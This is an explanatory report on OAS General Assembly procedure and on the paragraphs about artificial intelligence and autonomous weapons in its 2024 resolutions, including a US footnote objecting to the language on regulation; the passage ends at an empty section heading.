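# Artificial intelligence in the resolutions of the OAS General Assembly since 2020

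## How the OAS General Assembly adopts resolutions and gives mandates

The Organization of American States (OAS) is an organization of countries in North, Central and South America and the Caribbean. Its principal organ, the General Assembly, meets in regular session once a year and adopts resolutions and declarations. Since 2020, some resolutions on subjects such as human rights or international law have included paragraphs on artificial intelligence (AI). How much these paragraphs matter depends on the procedure that produced them and on the Assembly's powers.

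The OAS's founding treaty is the *Charter of the Organization of American States* (1997), in force since 1951 and amended several times. Article 2 lists the organization's purposes, which include peace and security, representative democracy and cooperation for development. The OAS usually groups its work into four "pillars": democracy, human rights, security and development. But in the OAS's *Declaration of San Salvador on Citizen Security in the Americas* (2011), the foreign ministers also counted peace and cooperation as pillars.

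### Votes and consensus

Each member state has one vote in the Assembly, whatever its size or its share of the budget. Under Article 59 of the Charter, most decisions need an absolute majority of the member states, though people often call this a simple majority. The majority is counted from the whole membership and not just the states that vote, so an abstention or an absence has the same effect as a vote against. The same rule applied in the Permanent Council, the standing body of ambassadors in Washington, after Venezuela's 2024 presidential election. ALnavío reported in *Consejo de la OEA no aprobó resolución que exigía a Venezuela revelar* that a draft demanding the publication of the voting records won 17 votes with none against, but failed because 11 states abstained and five were absent. A few Assembly decisions need two thirds of the members, including those on the budget, the agenda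 and the admission of a new state.

The Assembly seldom votes. By custom, delegations negotiate a text until nobody insists on a vote, and it then passes by consensus. According to the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO, 2021), the 2020 session produced 17 resolutions and one declaration, and only two of the resolutions went to a vote. Both concerned elections. The one on Nicaragua passed by 20 votes to 2 with 12 abstentions, and the one on Venezuela by 21 to 4 with 9 abstentions. Consensus gives a single unhappy delegation more influence over the wording than its one vote would, since the others will often soften a sentence to win its agreement.

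### From a draft to a published text

A resolution usually begins when one member state's permanent mission in Washington writes a draft and looks for co-sponsors. An OAS list of drafts for the 2014 session, for example, includes a text on public defenders presented by Argentina and co-sponsored by Chile, Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic and Paraguay. The Committee on Juridical and Political Affairs (CAJP), a committee of the Permanent Council, approved a second revision on May 15, nearly three weeks before the session opened. The list also includes an Ecuadorian draft on peace in the Americas that a committee approved "ad referendum" of seven delegations, including the United States, Canada and Mexico. A delegation that agrees ad referendum accepts the text provisionally but has yet to confirm its agreement, typically because it is waiting for instructions from its capital.

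Most of the bargaining takes place in these committees, paragraph by paragraph. The OAS's human rights draft, *Promoción y protección de derechos humanos* (2019), was in its tenth revision when the CAJP finished with it in mid-June, less than two weeks before the session in Medellín. Each paragraph is followed by the date on which the delegations agreed to it, ranging from May 9 to June 13. A bracket next to one paragraph shows that Brazil had yet to confirm. That paragraph would instruct the General Secretariat, the permanent staff of the OAS, to propose a voluntary fund for refugee work by the end of the year.

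The committee's text then goes to the Permanent Council, which also serves as the Assembly's preparatory committee. Development drafts can instead go through the Inter-American Council for Integral Development (CIDI), because the Charter lets either council submit proposals to the Assembly. The heading of a 2022 draft on international law, OAS's *Derecho internacional* (2022), records the next steps. The Permanent Council considered the text on September 29 and sent it to the plenary, recommending that the Assembly's General Committee take up the unresolved passages. The version of October 5, the opening day in Lima, includes further changes that delegations requested from September 30 onward.

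All the participating member states sit on the General Committee, which works during the session and reports to the plenary. The committee can also reject drafts, as it did in 2017 with ten Venezuelan proposals, including one on the wall that the United States planned on its border with Mexico. Several states objected that the drafts had arrived at the last moment and dealt with complex subjects that needed more study, as Diario La Región reported in *Asamblea de la OEA rechaza 10 proyectos presentados por Venezuela* (2017). Under the OAS's *Amendments to the Rules of Procedure of the General Assembly* (2000), however, delegations need to have had a proposal in all four official languages for only 12 hours before they discuss it, and two thirds of the member states can waive even that requirement in the plenary.

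By the time a text reaches the plenary, there is often little left to negotiate. The Assembly approved the Declaration of Asunción and 14 resolutions, including the one on international law, in a single day, June 27, 2024 (OAS, 2024).

The June 2026 session in Panama gives a rough measure of how much the delegations settle beforehand. The Permanent Council finished its preparations on June 17. Laura Gil, the Assistant Secretary General, then counted 16 draft resolutions and declarations, 14 of which already had consensus from the talks in Washington, according to Newsroom Panama's *Multilateralism, Democracy, and Venezuela Set the Agenda*. The first plenary session adopted a declaration on Nicaragua and a series of resolutions, as La Prensa reported in *Estos son los temas que aprobó la OEA en sus primeras jornadas* (2026). The Declaration of Panama took longer, and member states approved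 it close to midnight on June 25 amid reservations and political differences, according to La Prensa's *La OEA cerró su asamblea con la Declaración de Panamá entre reservas* (2026). The committee revisions from the preceding weeks are therefore usually a better place to trace the origin of a particular sentence than the plenary debate.

A resolution's wording can still change slightly after adoption. A Style Committee of four delegations, one for each official language (English, French, Portuguese and Spanish), corrects defects of form, makes the versions match, and refers anything it cannot correct to the Permanent Council. Meanwhile, the OAS publishes a provisional text. The 2024 volume, OAS's *Declaraciones y resoluciones aprobadas por la Asamblea General* (2024), is dated June 29, the day after the session closed, and carries a warning that it is subject to style revision; certified texts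 followed. The 2025 volume was still provisional in October 2025, four months after its session, so quotations from it may differ slightly from the final wording.

### Omnibus resolutions, recitals and operative paragraphs

The Assembly now puts much of its business into omnibus resolutions, which each cover many subjects. In 2024 it adopted one each on human rights, democracy, international law and security. The 2022 draft on international law includes private international law, cyberspace, arms manufacturers and sea-level rise. Going by the numbering in the OAS's *Declarations and Resolutions of the General Assembly*, the Assembly adopted 82 resolutions in 2011 and 17 in 2020. Omnibus texts probably account for part of the drop. The number of resolutions therefore does not reliably show how many subjects the Assembly dealt with, and a subject can have its own section and its own tasks without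 appearing in a title.

The United Nations (2017) drafting guidance for its delegates describes a resolution as essentially one long sentence. The name of the organ comes first, then the preambular paragraphs, then the operative ones. OAS resolutions have the same structure. The preambular paragraphs, or recitals, open with words such as "recalling" or "recognizing" and give background and reasons, but do not order any action. The operative paragraphs follow the word "resolves" and are numbered. An omnibus resolution repeats this whole pattern in each section, restarting the numbering, so one resolution may have a dozen paragraphs numbered 1.

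The section on cyberspace in the 2022 draft shows the difference between recitals and operative paragraphs. In the recitals, which assign no tasks, the Assembly reaffirms that international law applies in cyberspace and recalls a report on the subject by the Inter-American Juridical Committee, the OAS advisory body of jurists. In the operative paragraphs, it asks the Department of International Law, a staff office, to train officials of states that request it, and asks several other OAS bodies to coordinate their help to states. These requests are mandates, which are tasks that an operative paragraph gives to an OAS body.

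The verb that opens an operative paragraph shows how strongly the Assembly is calling for action. "Instruct" (in Spanish *encomendar* or *instruir*) is an order, and the Assembly uses it for bodies under its authority. "Request" (*solicitar*) is more polite and is used with almost any addressee. The Assembly is more likely to urge (*instar*, *exhortar*), encourage or invite member states, often adding a qualifier such as "to the extent of their possibilities" or inviting them only to "consider" something. In the 2019 human rights draft, for example, the Assembly urges states to include the protection of human rights defenders in their laws, but only invites them to consider ratifying the treaties on statelessness.

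The verbs only roughly indicate how strong a mandate is. In the 2022 draft the Assembly both requests and instructs the CAJP to hold special sessions, with no visible difference in what it expects. It also "requests" studies from the Juridical Committee, which has the broadest possible technical autonomy under the Charter but must undertake the studies the Assembly assigns to it. The recipient, any deadline and any duty to report back often indicate as much about a mandate as the verb does.

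Mandates also outlast the year in which the Assembly gives them, so the organization may still have to work on a subject that a later resolution no longer mentions. OAS's *Derecho internacional* (2020), the resolution on international law, opens its operative part by instructing the Permanent Council, the General Secretariat and the other organs to continue earlier work. The 2022 draft gives the clause in full, instructing them to keep implementing the applicable mandates from previous resolutions assigned to the CAJP, unless a particular resolution provides otherwise.

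### Legal force

Under Article 54 of the Charter, the Assembly decides the OAS's general action and policy, determines the structure and functions of its organs, and approves its budget. These powers give it authority over the organization itself, but the Charter gives it no general power to make law for the member states. Under Article 1, the OAS has only the powers that the Charter expressly confers on it, and none of them authorizes it to intervene in matters within a state's internal jurisdiction.

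Under these articles, an ordinary resolution is an instruction to OAS bodies but only a recommendation to governments. The two councils answer directly to the Assembly and have the functions it assigns to them, and the Permanent Council must carry out any Assembly decision not assigned to another body. If the Assembly urges a state to pass a law, the state breaks no obligation under the resolution by doing nothing. Some decisions do bind states, such as those setting the quotas they pay toward the budget, but these concern the running of the organization.

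States that want binding rules among themselves need a treaty, which has a more demanding procedure than a resolution. A draft treaty is due 45 days before the session, and a state must ratify the finished text before it is bound. A resolution still has some political weight because it records wording that governments were prepared to accept, and delegations can return to that wording in the next negotiation.

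### Footnotes

A member state can use a footnote to record a reservation, or its own reading of a passage, without blocking adoption. The 2000 rules provide for delegations' statements on a resolution to appear in the minutes of the session, but states now commonly attach them to the resolution itself. A footnote can apply to a phrase, a section or a whole text. Delegations may announce one during negotiations. For example, a working version of the 2022 human rights resolution, OAS's *Promoción y protección de los Derechos Humanos* (2022), includes a note that Panama will present a footnote on one of the topics. PAHO reported that in 2020 Antigua and Barbuda footnoted every resolution and declaration that the Assembly adopted.

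A footnote does not change the paragraph it is attached to. The resolution is still adopted, and an OAS body given a task in that paragraph still has that task. A footnote also differs from a treaty reservation, which limits a state's obligations under the treaty, because an ordinary resolution creates no such obligations. The footnote publicly records that the state did not fully agree. Footnotes make consensus easier to reach but somewhat harder to interpret, because a text can pass without a vote while several governments reject parts of it, and a government that writes no footnote may be enthusiastic or indifferent.

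### The bodies and the sessions

Besides the Assembly, these are the bodies that negotiate its texts or receive its mandates:

| Body | Job |
|---|---|
| Permanent Council | Ambassadors of all member states; prepares the Assembly and carries out decisions that no other body has received |
| Committee on Juridical and Political Affairs (CAJP) | Permanent Council committee for human rights and international law |
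| Committee on Hemispheric Security (CHS) | Permanent Council committee for security |
| Inter-American Council for Integral Development (CIDI) | Council for economic, social, educational and scientific cooperation |
| Executive Secretariat for Integral Development (SEDI) | Staff office that supports CIDI, runs approved projects and reports on their results |
| Inter-American Juridical Committee | Eleven jurists who advise the OAS on law, study legal questions and draft principles and model laws |
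| Department of International Law | Staff office that serves the Juridical Committee and spreads knowledge of international law |
| General Secretariat | Permanent staff of the OAS, under the Secretary General |

The Assembly held seven regular sessions from 2020 to 2026. A resolution's code shows which session it comes from. For example, AG/RES. 2959 (L-O/20) is resolution 2959, from the fiftieth (L) ordinary session, in 2020.

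| Session | Place | Date | Resolution numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50th | Washington, D.C. | October 20–21, 2020 | 2948–2964 |
| 51st | Guatemala City (virtual) | November 10–12, 2021 | 2965–2981 |
| 52nd | Lima, Peru | October 5–7, 2022 | 2982–2996 |
| 53rd | Washington, D.C. | June 21–23, 2023 | 2997–3012 |
| 54th | Asunción, Paraguay | June 26–28, 2024 | 3013–3035 |
| 55th | Antigua and Barbuda | June 25–27, 2025 | Provisional volume, AG/doc.5903/25 |
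| 56th | Panama | June 2026, closing on June 25 | – |

The time between sessions varies. The Assembly met in Lima in autumn 2022 and then returned to its usual June date, so OAS bodies had only about eight and a half months to act on the Lima mandates before the next session opened.

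## What the adopted texts say about AI, 2020 to 2026

At its 2024 session in Asunción, the General Assembly addressed AI in at least three omnibus resolutions, on development (AG/RES. 3013), international law (AG/RES. 3030) and security (AG/RES. 3031). Most of the paragraphs on AI are short and call for meetings, studies, training or an exchange of experience. None of them calls for an OAS body to draft rules for AI. The Declaration of Asunción, the session's main political statement, lists cyberattacks among the threats to the region but does not mention AI.

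The table gives the paragraphs on AI and closely related technologies from the provisional Spanish text of the 2024 OAS volume. The entry for the other sessions does not mean that the Assembly ignored AI in those years.

| Session | Resolution | What it says | Who has the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3013, para. 8 | Discuss AI for development and share policies for safe and trustworthy AI | Member states, with support from SEDI |
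| 2024 | 3013, para. 9 | Expand a network of technology centers, two of which work on AI | Member states |
| 2024 | 3013, para. 10 | Expand technology training for young people | Member states |
| 2024 | 3030, section i, recitals | AI creates a need for regulation, and international law can help | Nobody |
| 2024 | 3030, section i, para. 1 | Hold activities on the legal aspects of ethical and responsible AI | Department of International Law |
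| 2024 | 3030, section iv, paras. 3–4 | Humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons, and states should recognize the dangers | Member states |
| 2024 | 3030, section vii, para. 1 | Discuss international law in cyberspace, including the effects of AI | CAJP and CHS jointly |
| 2024 | 3031, para. 9 | Hold a special session on AI during 2025 | CHS |
| 2024 | 3031, para. 10 | Study how to support the use of AI in public security | Secretariat for Multidimensional Security |
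| 2024 | 3031, para. 19 | Hold a special session on lethal autonomous weapons | CHS |
| 2024 | 3031, para. 58 | Support studies and training on emerging technologies and organized crime, including AI | Department against Transnational Organized Crime |
| 2024 | 3031, para. 119 | Help states manage new military technologies | Inter-American Defense Board |
| 2024 | 3017 and 3018 | Connectivity and telecommunications, with no mention of AI | – |
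| 2020–2023, 2025, 2026 | – | Not reviewed for AI paragraphs | – |

### AI as a tool for development

The development resolution is the most favorable to AI. In paragraph 8, the Assembly urges member states to discuss how to harness AI for social, economic and sustainable development, and to share good practices, strategies and policies for developing and deploying safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The paragraph also covers ways to protect data, including privacy policies, to reduce risks and possible harmful results.

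The Assembly also wants states to help one another acquire skills and technology, but only through voluntary transfers on mutually agreed terms, so no government or company has to hand over technology. As the 2021 OAS volume shows, the Assembly had already used this wording in its declaration that year on sustainable development after COVID-19, which does not mention AI.

SEDI has only a supporting role in paragraph 8. The Assembly addresses the paragraph to governments and sets no date for the dialogue. Elsewhere in the resolution, it gives SEDI much firmer instructions, such as to set up a hemispheric center for climate finance and report regularly to CIDI on its progress.

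Paragraph 9 concerns an existing network of "centers of excellence" in what the OAS calls transformative technologies. The Assembly lists these centers:

- a blockchain center in Hidalgo, Mexico
- a robotics and AI center in Colombia
- an AI center in Chile
- a center in Córdoba, Argentina, for technologies that support the circular economy, in which producers reuse materials instead of discarding them
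- a center for advanced materials and nanotechnology in Peru

The Assembly encourages states to strengthen and enlarge the network. It asks them to consider creating another center to map technological trends, analyze data and study likely future developments, so that governments can make better-informed decisions. AI is one of several fields covered in this paragraph of the text, and the Assembly provides no money for the centers.

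In paragraph 10, the Assembly encourages states to support the OAS's academy for young people in transformative technologies, which offers online courses, and to help find partners that can broaden the range of courses. The aim was to give 10,000 young people the skills and credentials for jobs in these technologies by the end of 2024, with a focus on women, rural and Indigenous communities and other underrepresented groups. This is the only numerical target among the paragraphs in the table, and its deadline was only six months after the session. The paragraph does not mention AI, so the target could also cover training in other technologies.

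Paragraph 42 of the same resolution encourages states to consider the results of a workshop on the future of work that Costa Rica hosted in May 2024. Participants discussed how technological advances and climate change affect jobs, and their recommendations were to go to the region's labor ministers in October. This paragraph does not name AI either.

Resolutions 3017 and 3018 deal with a more basic problem, digital access. The Assembly notes in the recitals of 3017, on connectivity, that the region lags behind others in adopting emerging technologies although it has one of the world's highest rates of smartphone use. In 3018, on the Inter-American Telecommunication Commission (CITEL), it cites an International Telecommunication Union estimate that a third of people in the region have no broadband access. The tasks in 3017 include expanding connections in rural areas and on the edges of large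 cities, and teaching digital skills and the risks of the technology in schools. These tasks could affect how many people can use AI, but neither resolution makes that link.

### AI, human rights and international law

Section i of the international law resolution contains the broadest statement on regulation. In a recital, the Assembly says that the potential effect of AI on people's lives and rights is still unknown, so regulation is needed to increase its benefits and opportunities for development while reducing its risks. The risks it names include effects on human rights and the biases "inherent" in machine-learning algorithms, which are programs that derive their rules from data. The United States disagreed with the wording on regulation in a footnote.

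In the same recital, the Assembly says that international law can develop principles and standards to strengthen states' efforts to regulate AI at the national level, so governments would still write and enforce the rules. In a second recital, it takes note of the United Nations' 2023 announcement of a high-level advisory body on AI, which would consider the technology's risks, opportunities and international governance.

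The task that follows is much narrower than the recital. The Assembly asks the Department of International Law to keep organizing activities that analyze and publicize subjects needing study from an international law perspective, particularly the legal aspects of the ethical and responsible use of AI. The activities are meant to help diplomats at the permanent missions, public officials of member states and OAS staff deal with these subjects in an informed way. The Assembly also asks the department to seek help from specialists, companies and other groups.

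The department must also publicize the results of two Inter-American Juridical Committee studies, one on responsibility for the use of information and communication technologies and the other on how AI-based technologies affect human rights, especially those of children and adolescents. The OAS was therefore already working on AI before the 2024 resolution, in which the Assembly mainly asked the department to bring that work to more people.

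Paragraph 1 sets no deadline and does not require the department to report back. In section v of the same resolution, by contrast, the Assembly asks the department to publicize the links between arms trafficking, arms companies and violence in armed conflicts, and to report the results to the CAJP. Without a similar clause in section i, it is harder to tell whether the department has done enough on AI, since almost any course or seminar on the subject would count.

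In section ii, the Assembly recognizes the Juridical Committee's declaration of inter-American principles on neuroscience, neurotechnologies (devices and methods that record or alter activity in the nervous system) and human rights. The declaration shows what a stronger legal response to AI could look like, but the 2024 resolution does not ask the committee for equivalent principles on AI. It does ask the committee to keep considering more subjects, including ones related to new information technologies, in private international law, which deals with cross-border disputes between people or companies. The committee could take up AI under that request but does not have to.

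AI appears again in section vii, on cyberspace. The Assembly asks the CAJP and the CHS to hold a joint session on the state of the global debate about how international law applies in cyberspace. The session should include the possible effects of AI and cover both peacetime and armed conflict. The Assembly asks the committees to take account of the different views on the subject, but gives no date for the session.

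The human rights and democracy resolutions also contain paragraphs on digital harms. In 3028, the Assembly calls on states to investigate attacks on human rights defenders, including the unlawful use of surveillance systems and the use of spyware. In 3029, it condemns hate speech, including online. Neither paragraph names AI, although surveillance systems may use it and people can use it to produce hateful material. The paragraph on spyware covers what someone does to a victim, whatever technology they use, so it may be easier to apply to new tools than one written specifically about AI.

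### AI in policing and organized crime

The security resolution has a separate heading on AI, "The use of artificial intelligence in multidimensional security". The OAS uses "multidimensional" for a view of security that includes crime, terrorism, disasters and other threats as well as military ones. Under this heading, the Assembly makes two requests.

In paragraph 9, the Assembly asks the CHS to hold a special session in 2025 to exchange information and best practices on AI and to hear about developments in other regional and global forums. The subject is broad enough to include AI's benefits and dangers. The Assembly does not ask the committee for recommendations or a plan.

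In paragraph 10, the Assembly asks the Secretariat for Multidimensional Security, the OAS staff office for security, to study how it could help states make more use of AI in public security and prevention programs. It says that such programs are fundamental for preventing crime and violence, improving border security and fighting transnational organized crime. The study is therefore about how the secretariat can help expand the use of AI, not whether governments should expand it. The paragraph sets no deadline and does not mention bias, privacy or human rights, though the secretariat could still include these subjects in its study.

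In paragraph 58, the Assembly asks the Department against Transnational Organized Crime to support states with studies and training on emerging technologies. These should identify the threats the technologies pose and their possible uses against money laundering and the financing of illegal activities. The Assembly singles out AI, virtual assets such as cryptocurrencies, and financial technology, along with their possible links to corruption.

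The Assembly could have gone further by requesting a model law on police use of AI. A model law does not bind governments, but it gives them a text to adapt. The Assembly makes such a request nearby, in paragraph 44, where it asks the secretariat to develop voluntary model legislation on private military and security companies for states to consider.

The tasks in the security resolution depend on the money available in the OAS budget and from other sources. Under paragraph 2, the CHS must publish a list of outstanding mandates before each regular session. Mandates lapse if they have been outstanding for more than five years because the organization lacked the capacity to carry them out, so the AI tasks of 2024 could lapse from mid-2029 if nobody has completed them. In resolution 3032, the Assembly asked the General Secretariat to estimate the cost of all the session's mandates within 30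 days, and required the 2025 budget to take their financing into account. According to the OAS list of sessions, the Assembly met on November 1, 2024, to deal with that budget.

### Autonomous weapons

The Assembly addresses autonomous weapons, which can select and attack a target without further human intervention, in both its international law and security resolutions. AI can enable these weapons to recognize and choose targets, but the paragraphs about them do not use the term "artificial intelligence", so a search of the volume for that term would miss them.

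Section iv of resolution 3030 covers international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict). One of its recitals takes note of a declaration that the Caribbean Community (CARICOM) adopted in September 2023. In that declaration, the Caribbean states expressed deep concern about the ethical, legal and humanitarian risks of autonomous weapons and called for urgent work on a binding international instrument with both prohibitions and regulations. The Assembly thereby acknowledges the Caribbean position without adopting it.

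Two operative paragraphs follow. Paragraph 3 invites states to consider joining treaties on humanitarian law, including those that ban or restrict particular weapons. It recalls that humanitarian law applies to all forms of armed conflict and to every type of weapon, past, present and future, including autonomous weapon systems. On this view, a state cannot escape its obligations by arguing that a weapon is too new to be mentioned in the treaties. The resolution only restates these obligations, which come from humanitarian law.

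In paragraph 4, the Assembly calls on states to recognize the dangers of proliferation and unintended escalation, the ethical considerations, the absence of human control over the use of force, and other human and social consequences. But recognizing a danger does not commit a state to any particular response. The paragraph does not specify how much human control a weapon needs or include a call for states to stop developing or buying such systems.

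In paragraph 19 of the security resolution, the Assembly also asks the CHS to hold a special session before the Assembly's 2025 session on the recommendations of a United Nations group of governmental experts. The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty for restricting weapons that cause excessive suffering or cannot distinguish civilians from combatants. It is meant to agree on elements of an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons "without prejudging its nature", so the result could be a treaty or something weaker. The Assembly also asks the CHS to consider inviting UN experts to speak about this work and the debate that led in 2023 to the first UN General Assembly resolution on these weapons.

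The two resolutions are compatible but differ in emphasis. In Resolution 3030, the Assembly records the Caribbean call for a binding instrument and names specific dangers. In Resolution 3031, it keeps to the UN group's more neutral terms and asks only for a discussion. Neither commits the OAS to supporting a ban or a treaty.

In paragraph 119 of the security resolution, the Assembly asks the Inter-American Defense Board, which advises the OAS on military matters, to help states manage the challenges of new technologies with defense uses. The board must share the armed forces' lessons and successful experiences twice a year. The paragraph names no technology, so the board can choose whether to include AI.

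### Differences in wording

The 2024 resolutions have no common definition of AI and do not describe its risks in the same way:

| Subject | Main purpose or concern | Safeguards or limits in the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Economic and social benefits | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI; data protection |
| International law | Bias and effects on human rights | National regulation; ethical and responsible use |
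| Public security | Crime prevention and border security | None in the paragraph requesting the study |
| Organized crime | Criminal use, and tools against money laundering | Identification of threats |
| Weapons | Escalation and absence of human control | Existing humanitarian law |

The division of labor among CIDI, the CAJP and the CHS probably explains much of this, since each body has its own specialists and earlier documents. But the same system can fall under several headings. Software that helps police predict where crimes will happen, for example, is a possible public security tool under 3031, but it can also produce the biased results that concern the Assembly in 3030 and process the personal data that 3013 says states should protect. The resolutions do not explain how OAS bodies should reconcile these aims. The joint session of the CAJP and the CHS is about cyberspace and would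 not necessarily cover police use of AI.

Whenever the Assembly gives an OAS body a task in the paragraphs listed above, it "requests" the work and never "instructs" the body to do it. The deadlines vary more. The CHS was to hold its AI session during 2025 and its session on autonomous weapons before the 2025 Assembly. The public security study and the joint session on cyberspace had no deadlines of their own.

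### Links with other years

The main subjects recur from one session to the next, so readers can follow them through the separate volumes. The table lists the corresponding resolutions in the 2021 OAS volume, OAS's *Declarations and Resolutions Adopted by the General Assembly* (2024), which covers the 2023 session, and the 2024 volume.

| Subject | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 2967 | 2997 | 3013 |
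| Telecommunications and connectivity | 2965, 2966 | 3000 | 3017, 3018 |
| Human rights | 2976 | 3003 | 3028 |
| Democracy | 2975 | 3004 | 3029 |
| International law | 2974 | 3005 | 3030 |
| Security | 2970 | 3009 | 3031 |

None of the resolutions from these three sessions has AI in its title, so the titles cannot show when AI first entered the texts.

In 2023 the Assembly renewed the mandates it had given CIDI in earlier sessions, including those in the 2022 development resolution, and kept the earlier texts in force. In 2024 it adopted a new set, which included the paragraphs on AI. The 2024 connectivity resolution also builds on earlier work, citing a 2021 resolution with 21 recommendations for extending telecommunications to rural and poorly served areas, and the regional agenda for digital transformation that heads of state and government adopted at the Summit of the Americas in June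 2022.

The 2024 resolution also repeats the main points of the 2022 draft's section on the law of cyberspace. Under the resolution, the General Secretariat, CITEL, the Inter-American Committee against Terrorism and the Inter-American Defense Board should coordinate. They are to help states that request it to apply the UN's voluntary norms of responsible behavior in cyberspace, and to build the expertise states need to develop national positions on how the law applies. The Assembly adds AI to this older program as one subject for the joint committee session, without giving it a separate legal process.

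## What footnotes and statements show of member states' positions

The clearest disagreement over AI in the Assembly's 2024 texts appears in the international law resolution, AG/RES. 3030. The United States let the resolution pass but used a footnote to object to the recital on the need to regulate AI.

### Whether AI must be regulated

| Point | Recital | United States footnote |
|---|---|---|
| Need for regulation | AI's unknown potential to affect people's lives and rights creates a need to regulate it | Without a fact-based assessment, it is an exaggeration to say that AI "has to be regulated" |
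| Main concern | Risks, biased algorithms and effects on human rights | Discouraging innovation and uses that could do widespread good |
| National rules | States are making efforts to regulate, which deserve support | Supports national governance or regulation, as appropriate, for safe and trustworthy AI |
| International law | Can supply principles and standards for national regulation | No comment |

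The assessment the United States has in mind would cover existing legal powers, policy aims and the role of AI in a particular context. Both the Assembly and the United States accept that governments may regulate AI. The Assembly treats uncertainty about AI as a reason to regulate, while the United States thinks governments need more facts about a particular use before they can call regulation necessary.

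Neither text contains a longer argument, but there is a good case for each. A defender of the recital could point out that people denied a loan by a biased program may never learn that a program made the decision, so complaints are a poor measure of the harm. Rules requiring companies to test their systems and disclose where they use them would produce some of the facts that the United States wants. Shared principles could also help small states that buy most of their AI abroad and have little bargaining power with its developers.

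The best argument for the American position is that AI is too varied for a general claim about regulation. A spam filter and a program that advises judges on bail may use similar methods, but they pose very different dangers. Laws on discrimination, privacy or product safety may already cover some of the harm. A government that starts by assuming it needs an AI law could duplicate those laws, or add costs that keep a useful medical tool off the market.

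This is a strong argument against a single law for all AI, but the Assembly does not call for one. It is a weaker argument for waiting, because the United States does not explain who should carry out the assessment or how governments should protect people in the meantime.

The United States was open to international texts on AI at the time. In March 2024, three months before the footnote, the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a resolution that the United States had proposed and more than 120 countries had co-sponsored. In *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2024) described the resolution as setting principles for the use of AI, including steps to manage its risks and protect privacy. The phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" in the resolution's title came from a recent US executive order, according to *The UN General Assembly Adopts US-Led Resolution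 on Safe, Secure and Trustworthy*. The United States used similar words in the OAS footnote, and the OAS General Assembly used the same phrase in its 2024 development resolution.

Several OAS members, including Argentina, the Bahamas, Canada, Chile and the Dominican Republic, supported that UN text by joining a US statement on the draft, published in the EEAS's *Joint Statement on the Proposed UNGA Resolution on Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024). None of these five wrote a footnote to the OAS recital. They may have seen no conflict between the two texts, or they may have thought the wording of a recital wasn't worth a dispute.

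### Where the footnote mark stands

The provisional Spanish text places the mark for the US footnote at the resolution's first recital, where the Assembly reaffirms the rules and principles of international law and the OAS Charter. The footnote is entirely about AI, so it almost certainly belongs to the AI recital a few lines further down. A reader who saw only the mark might think that the United States had reservations about international law as a whole.

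This is probably an editing mistake, because the provisional volume has several others. One footnote to the security resolution is an instruction to list meetings in chronological order, and the number of an annual report still contains the placeholder "xxxx".

The wording also differs. The United States footnote quotes the phrase "has to be regulated", but the Spanish recital refers to "the need for its regulation". The difference may come from translation, or the footnote may respond to an earlier draft. It hardly affects the meaning, but anyone quoting the exchange should use the certified text.

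### Norms in cyberspace and other US reservations

The United States wrote five of the seven footnotes to the 2024 international law resolution. The other two, from Mexico and Trinidad and Tobago, are on the section about arbitrary detention in relations between states.

One of the US footnotes concerns the UN norms of responsible state behavior in cyberspace. The Assembly calls these norms voluntary and non-binding in a recital, but not in the paragraph that asks OAS bodies to help states apply them. In its footnote to that paragraph, the United States notes that the norms are political commitments within a framework that UN members have endorsed. This guards against reading the norms as legal duties. The footnote does not mention AI, and the United States wrote no footnote to the preceding paragraph, which asks two committees to discuss the possible effects of AI on international law in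 cyberspace.

The remaining US footnotes similarly limit the legal conclusions that others might draw:

- On arms companies, the United States says that obligations under international law generally apply to states and not to private actors.
- On sea-level rise, it says that it is not a party to the American Convention on Human Rights and does not consider the Inter-American Court's interpretations authoritative.
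- On satellites, it says that a UN committee is the main forum and that the OAS should avoid duplicating or undermining the committee's work.

These footnotes are not about AI, but the United States could make the same arguments if the OAS began to draft principles for AI companies or duplicated talks at the UN.

The practice also predates the debate on AI. In the OAS's 2020 resolution on international law, the United States noted in a footnote that it is not a party to the 1954 Convention on Diplomatic Asylum. In the 2023 OAS declaration on migrant children, it objected that neither treaties nor customary law establish a "right to identity". The AI footnote fits this habit of correcting general statements before anyone can cite them as agreed, so it may reflect government lawyers' caution as much as a policy on AI.

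### The Caribbean call for a treaty on autonomous weapons

In its 2023 declaration, CARICOM called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, a much firmer position than the Assembly as a whole has taken. Fourteen of CARICOM's 15 full members also belong to the OAS, so a large group within the Assembly holds this position.

The argument for a treaty is that existing humanitarian law leaves each government to judge whether its own weapon is lawful. A treaty could ban some systems and set common limits for the rest. Opponents can reply that existing law is sufficient and states need only apply it, citing the Assembly's own reminder that humanitarian law covers every type of weapon. A treaty would also not bind a military power that refused to join. CARICOM's case is stronger where the existing rules are unclear, such as on how much control a person must keep over an attack.

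Support for UN work on these weapons extends beyond the Caribbean. Brazil, Costa Rica, Guatemala, Mexico and Trinidad and Tobago were among the sponsors of the UN General Assembly draft resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). Antigua and Barbuda, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador and Honduras also co-sponsored it, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre reports that the UN General Assembly adopted the resolution in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. The United States neither voted against it nor abstained.

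Brazil, Costa Rica, Guatemala and Mexico again sponsored the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), and Cuba and Venezuela joined them. The sponsor lists are a good indication of which governments would welcome stronger language at the OAS, but they do not show who proposed the OAS paragraphs. Sponsoring a UN resolution that continues discussions is also a smaller step than calling for a treaty.

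Campaigners also tried to influence the OAS. *Re(x)sisting digital dehumanization*, by the Paraguayan digital rights group TEDIC, describes the exhibits on autonomous weapons that the group took to three events around the 2024 Assembly. Participants in one of these events, a human rights seminar, marched afterward to the Assembly's venue on June 26. The Assembly adopted the international law resolution the next day, so the march probably came too late to affect its wording. TEDIC had been meeting Paraguayan officials and civil society groups about these weapons before the session, but its account does not connect those meetings to the resolution.

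No state wrote a footnote to the paragraphs on autonomous weapons in either the international law or the security resolution. The lack of a US footnote is more significant than most because the United States corrected so many other passages of the international law resolution. It could apparently accept a text that noted CARICOM's call without endorsing it.

### Online speech and reservations to whole resolutions

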